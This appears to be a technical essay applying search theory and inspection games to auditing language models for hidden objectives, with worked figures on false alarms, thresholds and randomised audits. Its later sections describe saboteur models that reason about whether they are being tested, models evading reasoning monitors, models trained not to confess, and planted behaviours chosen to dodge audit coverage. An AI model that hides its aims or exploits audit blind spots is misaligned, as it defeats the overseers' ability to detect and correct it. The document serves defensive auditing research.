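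Komiya and colleagues want searchers to investigate contacts promptly because the target can move away. A saved copy of a model doesn't change, so an auditor can collect contacts first and then start with those that have the highest probability of being real per hour of checking. A contact with a 5% chance of being real that takes ten minutes to check should come before one with a 14% chance that takes two hours. Dismissals also remain valid for that copy. After further training, the same habit might have a different cause, so an auditor can't always assume that an earlier identification still holds.

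### What an alarm is worth

Suppose a method raises an alarm for 60% of models with a hidden objective (its sensitivity) and for 20% of models without one (its false-alarm rate). If the prior probability π is 5%, the probability of an objective after an alarm is

(0.05 × 0.6)/(0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 0.03/0.22 = 14%.

If the method raises no alarm, the probability that the model has an objective is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.76) = 2.6%. Most alarms are false because there are 19 benign models for every model with an objective, and a model with an objective is only three times as likely to trigger an alarm.

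A second alarm would raise the probability to 32% and a third to 59%, but only if false alarms are independent. If a harmless quirk caused the first alarm, it would probably cause the others too, so the probability would stay near 14%.

If investigators check every alarm and never make mistakes, an audit that ends with no confirmed finding has m = 0.4, and the probability of an objective falls to 2.1%. If they wrongly dismiss a quarter of the real alarms, the method and the investigation together find only 45% of objectives, so m is 0.55 and the probability falls only to 2.8%. The final value of m therefore has to include objectives that investigators wrongly dismiss as well as those the method fails to detect.

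### Choosing a threshold

Most methods produce a score, and the auditor decides how high it must be to count as a contact. Raising this threshold reduces investigation time but also the number of targets found. The auditor can use the index of Kress and colleagues to choose the best threshold, which is the one with the highest ratio of detection probability to expected effort.

The table assumes that scores for models with and without an objective follow normal distributions with the same spread, and that one threshold gives the 60% and 20% in the example. A look takes one unit of effort. The last three columns give the detection probability per unit of effort when a target is present and a false alarm takes 1, 10 or 100 units to resolve.

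| False-alarm rate | Sensitivity | 1 unit | 10 units | 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86% | 58% | 14% | 1.7% |
| 20% | 60% | 50% | 20% | 2.9% |
| 10% | 43% | 39% | 21% | 3.9% |
| 2% | 17% | 17% | 14% | 5.6% |

When checking an alarm takes little effort, the auditor should accept a false-alarm rate of about 50%. When it takes as much effort as a hundred looks, a rate near 2% is better, even though each look then misses five out of six targets. The lower rate works only if later looks are independent, which reruns of the same probe are not.

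Some searchers must decide immediately whether a contact is the target, without investigating it. Kalbaugh's *Optimal Search Density for a Stationary Target Among Stationary False Targets* (1993) considers the case where the search ends once the searcher decides that it is. *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, by Kish, Jacques and Pachter, studies the sensor threshold for an airborne weapon searching among false targets. Similarly, an automatic rule that blocked a model's release after a single alarm would need a high threshold, because a false alarm would block the release without being investigated.

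In the study of agents that look for harmful fine-tuning, the pooled investigations caught only slightly fewer attacks with a 1% false-alarm rate than with a 5% rate. If the prior probability of an attack is 5%, an alarm raises it to 73% at the stricter threshold and 37% at the looser one. Without an alarm, it falls to 2.6% and 2.4%, respectively. The stricter threshold is therefore better unless checking a false alarm takes very little effort.

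### False findings from inside a model

The label of a sparse-autoencoder feature usually summarises the texts that activate the feature most strongly. A feature labelled "deception" may be active because the model is reading about a fraud, so its label is at best a contact. If a reader would find one label in a hundred suspicious in a benign model, reading a thousand labels would produce ten false contacts, which would take five hours to check at half an hour each.

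Steering a model towards honesty can also make it admit to faults it lacks, as happened in AuditBench. If steering made 80% of models with a hidden objective and 60% of benign models confess to having one, a confession would raise the probability that a model has a hidden objective from 5% to only 6.6%. AuditBench's results include no false-alarm rates, so they can't be used for this calculation.

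The deception probes that Seth and Sankarapu cite have a measured false-alarm rate of 1% per response, but an auditor has to judge a whole model. In 2,300 honest responses, such a probe would raise about 23 false alarms, so nearly every benign model would trigger it at least once. If one response in a thousand were deceptive, the expected number of alarms would rise to about 25, a difference well within chance variation, and only 9% of the flagged responses would be deceptive.

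A probe with a low average false-alarm rate can also have a high rate on particular topics. A probe trained on lies about financial crime may have partly learned to recognise the topic. If one in two hundred honest responses in a test is about fraud, the probe could flag all of those and still have a false-alarm rate of only 0.5%. Testing for this requires honest and deceptive responses on the same subjects.

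Evidence on false alarms in complete audits that combine several methods comes from very few benign models. In the sandbagging trial, Taylor and colleagues' blue team ended up flagging all five models, so its flags did not distinguish sandbaggers from benign models. The researcher in Treutlein and colleagues' trial flagged neither of two benign models, but a method with a 78% false-alarm rate would have a 5% chance of the same result.

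### Confirming a finding

The most direct way to check a finding is to run the same procedure on a benign control model, which lacks the suspected objective, and discount the finding if it appears there too. The control should have similar training and cover the same topics, since differences in either could otherwise explain why the results differ. For instance, an ordinary chat model is a poor control for a model trained on thousands of documents about AI regulation.

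Establishing a low false-alarm rate requires many benign control models. If none of 20 triggers an alarm, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 14%. At that rate, with a sensitivity of 60% and a prior of 5%, a model that triggers an alarm would have an 18% chance of having an objective. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the chance would be 76%. Ruling out rates above 1% with the same confidence takes about 300 benign models with no alarms.

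An auditor can also check a finding by using it to predict something new about the model's behaviour. The AuditBench agent did this when it followed up features about AI governance with questions about AI policy. The biased answers were much stronger evidence than the feature labels, because they showed the behaviour itself. The auditor should choose the questions before seeing any answers and also ask them of a control model, because almost any model will give a few answers that look biased if it is asked enough questions.

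An auditor can test whether the model uses a feature or direction by intervening on it. Removing it and seeing the suspicious behaviour disappear is better evidence than adding it and seeing the behaviour appear, because adding a strong enough "deception" vector to its activations might make even a benign model behave deceptively. The auditor can also use a random vector of the same size as a control, since large changes to activations can disrupt a model's behaviour whatever their direction.

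Interventions can also fail, as about half of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' attempts to change a planned rhyme did. Suppose an intervention confirms half of real findings and 5% of false ones. The probability of an objective, 14% after a first alarm, would then rise to 61% if the intervention succeeded and fall to 8% if it failed. A failed intervention is therefore a reason to give the finding lower priority, but not to mark it as a false target.

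## Searching for something that hides on purpose

The search plans so far start from prior masses that don't depend on the plan. But a submarine captain who knows where aircraft usually patrol will go elsewhere, so the plan affects where the target is. A search game replaces the prior with a second player, the hider, who chooses the cell and tries to avoid detection. Hohzaki (2016), in *Search Games*, notes that Morse and George Kimball used game theory in 1951 to analyse how aircraft could stop submarines from passing through restricted waters.

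### Equal coverage in every cell

Suppose that detection is exponential and a unit of effort costs the same in every cell. The searcher divides a budget K, and the hider picks a cell knowing the plan. The hider will choose the cell with the lowest coverage, α_i x_i, so the searcher should make coverage the same everywhere by spending effort in proportion to 1/α_i. Coverage is then K/S in every cell, where S = Σ 1/α_i is the effort needed to add one unit of coverage to all of them. Wherever the hider goes, the miss probability is

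m = exp(−K/S).

The searcher can't do better against a hider who chooses cell i with probability p_i = 1/(α_i S). Against this hider, the average coverage of the target is Σ p_i α_i x_i = Σ x_i/S = K/S, however the searcher divides the budget. Because exp(−y) is convex, uneven coverage with this average gives a higher miss probability than even coverage. The hider can therefore guarantee an escape probability of at least exp(−K/S), and the searcher can keep it from going higher. If costs differ between cells, c_i/α_i replaces 1/α_i throughout.

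In a three-cell example, the detection rates are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, so S = 1 + 2 + 4 = 7. With K = 7, the equalising plan misses the target 36.8% of the time. The table compares this plan with the one that would be optimal if the target were equally likely to be in each cell.

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Hider's best probabilities | 14.3% | 28.6% | 57.1% |
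| Equalising plan, effort | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Equalising plan, chance of escape | 36.8% | 36.8% | 36.8% |
| Plan for equal priors, effort | 1.99 | 2.59 | 2.42 |
| Plan for equal priors, chance of escape | 13.7% | 27.3% | 54.7% |

A searcher who assumes the target is equally likely to be in any cell expects to miss it 31.9% of the time, but a hider who knows the plan goes to cell 3 and escapes 54.7% of the time. The equalising plan protects against this, although it misses the target 4.9 percentage points more often if the searcher's assumption is correct.

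A compromise can give up much less when the target is placed at random. Suppose the searcher thinks there is a 10% chance that a hider chose the cell knowing the plan, and a 90% chance that the target landed in one of the three cells at random. The best plan then allocates 1.83, 2.27 and 2.91 units to the cells. Compared with the plan for equal priors, it raises the chance of missing a randomly placed target by only 0.3 percentage points, to 32.2%, and lowers the hider's chance of escape by 6.3 points, to 48.3%.

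The difference is larger when one cell is much harder to search than the rest. In the earlier example of nine cells with a rate of 1 and one with a rate of 0.1, the optimal plan for equal priors put none of its first 20.7 units of effort into the hard cell. After those 20.7 units, the searcher estimates a 19% chance of having missed the hider, but a hider in the hard cell is certain to have escaped. The equalising plan would have given the hard cell 53% of the effort from the start and limited the hider's chance of escape to 34%.

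If some cell has a detection rate of zero, a deliberate hider who knows about it will go there, and no search plan can find them. Then m is 1, so a search that finds nothing is no evidence that the hider is absent. If the target is instead placed by chance, such a cell limits how low m can fall.

*The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* argues that nobody can maximise the true detection probability. A searcher can still maximise its lowest value over all the cells, and the equalising plan does this. Under that plan, the searcher's estimate of the detection probability also equals the true one, whatever prior the searcher uses.

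### Looks that can't be divided

The game is harder when effort comes in whole looks. Suppose a look in cell i takes effort c_i and, if the hider is there, finds it with probability a_i. The hider stays in one cell and tries to maximise the expected effort of the search. If the searcher knew the probability p_i that the hider is in each cell i, the index rule would give the best order of looks. A natural choice for the hider is therefore the equalising strategy, which makes p_i proportional to c_i/a_i. Every cell then has the same index at the start, so the searcher has no reason to prefer any first look.

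Whether this is the hider's best strategy depends on what happens after the first look. Suppose looks cost 1 and succeed with probability 0.75 in cell A and 0.5 in cell B. The equalising strategy hides in A 40% of the time. The searcher's best replies consist of blocks of three looks, either A, B, B or B, A, B. If all three fail, the probabilities return to their starting values. Repeating A, B, B finds a hider in A after 2 looks on average and a hider in B after 3.33. Repeating B, A, B takes 3 looks for A and 2.67 for B. A searcher who picks the first sequence 20% of the time and the second 80%, at random, needs 2.8 looks on average wherever the hider is. The hider can't gain by favouring one cell, so the equalising strategy is optimal.

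Lidbetter's *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games* (2025) gives an example where the equalising strategy is not optimal. Each look again costs 1, but now succeeds with probability 1/2 in A and 15/16 in B, so the equalising strategy hides in A 65% of the time. The searcher's best replies use blocks of five looks, with one look in B that comes either first or second. If it comes second, the searcher needs 2.53 looks on average to find a hider in A and 2.33 to find one in B. If it comes first, the averages are 3.07 and 1.33. A is the better hiding place in both cases, so the hider should use it more than 65% of the time.

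The hider's best strategy is to hide in A 79% of the time. The searcher should then always start in A, and A and B are equally good choices only for the second look. The searcher looks in B once per block, on the second look with probability 84% and on the third with probability 16%, and needs 2.49 looks on average to find the hider. If the hider used the equalising strategy, the searcher would need an average of 2.46.

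The equalising strategy makes B too attractive to the searcher because it ignores what the searcher learns from a miss. One failed look in B nearly rules it out, while a failed look in A leaves a lot of doubt. *Computing Optimal Strategies for a Search Game in Discrete Locations* (Clarkson and Lin, 2023) measures this "future benefit" by −ln(1 − a_i)/c_i. The equalising strategy was suboptimal in 3,049 of 5,000 randomly generated two-cell games. In all but 48 of those 3,049, the hider did better by hiding more often in the cell with the lower future benefit.

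### What mathematicians have solved

Norris studied the game for two cells in 1962, and Bram extended it to any number of cells a year later. Few general solutions have followed. In 1978, Roberts and Gittins studied two cells with equal costs, in cases where k failed looks in one cell reduce that cell's probability by the same factor as k + 1 failed looks in the other. They proved that the equalising strategy is optimal in all such cases if k is at most 12. For larger k it is not always optimal, though the two cells are then nearly alike. Gittins and Roberts later showed numerically that the equalising strategy is a good approximation with more cells.

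In 1991, Ruckle solved the game for two cells with equal costs when a look in one cell always finds the hider if the hider is there. The equalising strategy is optimal only if a look in the other cell succeeds with probability at least 0.618. If that probability is between 0.382 and 0.618, the hider favours the harder cell so much that the searcher looks there once before being free to choose either cell.

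The searcher has infinitely many possible sequences, so it wasn't obvious that an optimal strategy existed. *A Classical Search Game in Discrete Locations* (Clarkson, Lin and Glazebrook, 2022) proves that both players have one, and that the hider's uses every cell with positive probability. If the hider never used a cell, the searcher would have no reason to look there, and that cell would be a perfect hiding place. The paper also proves that the searcher never needs to choose among more sequences than there are cells.

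Clarkson and Lin turned these results into an algorithm. It starts with a few search sequences and works out the hider's best strategy against a searcher limited to them. It then adds the searcher's best reply to that strategy and repeats. Each round gives upper and lower bounds on the expected time to find the hider, and the bounds eventually meet. In tests on varied games, the algorithm took about seven rounds with two cells and 113 with eight to reach an accuracy of one part in a million.

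They also measured how often the equalising strategy is exactly optimal, with costs drawn at random between 1 and 5.

| Cells | Detection probabilities from 0.1 to 0.9 | Detection probabilities from 0.5 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 43% | 87% |
| 3 | 21% | 92% |
| 5 | 7% | 98% |

It wasn't always optimal, but in 95% of the more varied games its expected cost was within 1.8% of the best possible. It works best when looks are reliable, because the search is then likely to end before the indices diverge.

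### When the searcher has to randomise

When effort is finely divisible and detection is exponential, the searcher can announce the equalising plan in advance and lose nothing. When effort comes in whole looks, using a fixed order can lengthen the search. If ten cells each need one look that never misses, a hider who knows the order will choose the last cell and won't be found until the tenth look. A random order finds the hider after 5.5 looks on average. Tossing a coin to choose between the list and its reverse works equally well, as Bui, Lidbetter and Lin (2023) proved in *Optimal Pure Strategies for a Discrete Search Game*.

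They also showed that randomising isn't always necessary. For identical cells, some fixed sequence is optimal if a look in the hider's cell succeeds with probability at most one half, but none is if the probability is higher. Ruckle had already found such a sequence for a probability of exactly one half, in which the searcher goes through the list backwards once, then forwards repeatedly. The later passes compensate for the cells searched late in the first. If looks are more reliable, the first pass finds the hider too often for later passes to make up the difference.

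In the example with success probabilities of 0.75 in cell A and 0.5 in cell B, repeating the sequence B, A, B, A, B, B finds the hider after 2.8 looks on average, whichever cell the hider is in. A fixed sequence therefore does as well as the random choice. Bui and colleagues argue that fixed sequences are easier to justify to commanders when lives are at stake.

Randomising matters most when there are fewer looks than cells. Suppose the searcher has a single look, which detects a hider in the chosen cell with probability 1, 0.5 or 0.25, depending on the cell. A hider who knows the searcher's fixed choice can always avoid it. In the solution to a simple game in Hohzaki's survey, both players choose cell i with probability proportional to 1/a_i, where a_i is the detection probability in that cell. Here those probabilities are 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, and the searcher succeeds one time in seven, wherever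 the hider is.

### Hiders that move or wait

Hohzaki classifies search games by what each player can do. The hider may stay in one place, move, or divide resources among several places, and the searcher may travel or distribute effort. In a princess-and-monster game, for instance, both players move in the dark until they come close to each other. In an accumulation game, the hider conceals several treasures and wins if the searcher doesn't collect enough of them in time.

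A hider who can change cells after every failed look is harder to find. Norris showed that this hider should choose a cell afresh each time with the equalising probabilities, so that the searcher learns nothing from failed looks about where the hider is now. The expected cost is Σ c_i/a_i. In the example with detection probabilities of 0.75 and 0.5, it rises from 2.8 looks to 3.33.

Other opponents can choose when to do something forbidden. In Melvin Dresher's 1962 inspection game, designed for arms-control treaties, a country can break a treaty once during a series of stages, and an inspector can visit at only some of those stages. A visit always exposes a violation at that stage. The inspector gains 1 for catching a violation and loses 1 for missing it. Solving the game backwards from the last stage gives the probability of a visit at each stage.

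With ten stages and three visits, the inspector should visit the first stage with probability 26%, so a violation there succeeds 74% of the time. If the inspector announces the three dates, a violation on any other date always succeeds. The country in Dresher's game sees each visit when it happens. If it couldn't, three randomly chosen visits would catch a violation 30% of the time. A developer who can thoroughly audit only three of ten checkpoints faces a similar problem if something or someone can respond to the schedule.

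### Who hides in a model?

The equalising plan's guarantee holds for a target in any cell, whether a person or chance put it there, provided that the detection rates are right. The presence of a hider affects whether the guarantee is worth what the searcher gives up for it. In the exponential game, the hider knows the plan and the rates and can choose any cell, but can't lower the rates.

A person who plants a behaviour comes closest to this description. An employee or an outsider who tampers with training data can read about auditing tools, try them on other models, and choose a triggering context that the tools cover badly. After the model is trained, the behaviour stays where it is, as in the game with a stationary hider. But the person may also be able to make the behaviour harder to detect everywhere, which the game doesn't allow. Halving all three rates in the example would double S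 and raise the guaranteed miss probability from 36.8% to 60.7%.

Trials provide little evidence about how auditors fare against such a person. Treutlein and colleagues' auditor was more than 97% confident about each of the three saboteurs, which made no effort to hide. The blue team in the sandbagging trial did much worse against a red team that was trying to deceive it. The theory predicts a difference in this direction, but the trials also differed in the models, the behaviours and the auditors' methods.

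A model that reasons about being audited could itself be a hider. In one of Treutlein and colleagues' audit conversations, a saboteur model considered whether the situation was a test and whether behaving well would earn it more autonomy. The model was a poor hider, because the same written reasoning stated its hidden goal. Its training had also included documents about a model that sabotages Anthropic, so the example doesn't show that such reasoning arises on its own. OpenAI ran tests in which models evaded monitors of their written reasoning, mostly when instructed to, and these are better evidence that models can hide.

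Such a model can choose when to act, but probably not which layer represents its objective. The game therefore fits a search over triggering contexts better than a search over parts of the network. The model would also have to guess which conversations are tests and how likely each is to expose it. Since it can decide again in every conversation, it resembles Dresher's country more than a hider who stays in one cell. Treutlein and colleagues leave it to future work to test saboteurs that conceal their aims or recognise tests.

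Training can produce hidden targets without anyone intending it. Suppose each model has a target equally likely to be in any of the three cells, and a developer rejects every model in which an audit finds something. If the audit follows the optimal plan for equal priors, the surviving targets are in the three cells with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. These are the hider's best probabilities, because an optimal search that fails leaves the probability of each cell proportional to 1/α_i. The first audit misses 31.9% of the targets, and a second, independent audit with the same plan would miss 41.0% of the survivors.

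If the developer kept repeating that audit and rejecting models, nearly all the remaining targets would end up in cell 3. A deliberate hider wouldn't always go there, because a searcher who expected it could spend all seven units on that cell and miss only 17.4% of the time. Selection depends only on past audits, so an auditor who changes the plan has an advantage that a searcher in the game doesn't have.

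Training a model on audit results can go further than selection by changing the signs an audit detects while leaving the behaviour in place. AuditBench gives some evidence that this is possible, since its agent was less successful on models that researchers had deliberately trained not to confess. The result doesn't show how often ordinary training has the same effect.

### Auditing when something may be hiding

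A hider who knows the search plan can choose the least-covered cell, so only the coverage of that cell matters. An auditor who has run a thousand conversations about sabotage and none about elections gains nothing from another thousand about sabotage if the hider can choose elections. The next unit of effort should go where α_i x_i is lowest, even if the auditor thinks the target is more likely to be elsewhere. If the auditor considers deliberate hiding possible but unlikely, shifting a smaller amount of effort towards badly covered cells gives some protection, as in the compromise plan.

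When there are too many scenarios to cover, the auditor should choose among them at random and keep the choice secret. Suppose 1% of the scenarios in a large pool would reveal a planted behaviour. If the auditor draws 106 scenarios from the pool at random, the number of default seed instructions in Petri, there is a 66% chance that at least one will reveal it. If the auditor always used the same published 106, a person could plant a behaviour that none of them reveals. Randomising doesn't help with scenarios that aren't in the pool, so part of the budget should go to writing new ones.

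Developers also need some auditing methods whose results never influence training. Suppose an audit misses a target 31.9% of the time, and the developer retrains the model after every discovery and repeats the audit until it finds nothing. If retraining always removes the discovered target, the chance that a target survives the whole process stays at 31.9%. If retraining moves half of the discovered targets to a random cell and removes the rest, the chance rises to 48%. It rises to 82% if retraining moves nine in ten, and to 100% if it moves all of them, because the process then stops only when the audit misses.

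A method that the developer saves for the final model avoids this problem as long as nobody retrains the model in response to its findings. After such retraining, a clean result from the same method is weaker evidence, and the developer needs another method that training hasn't affected. Selection can also weaken a saved method that has the same blind spots as the methods used during development, because the targets that survive those methods are the ones the saved method is most likely to miss.
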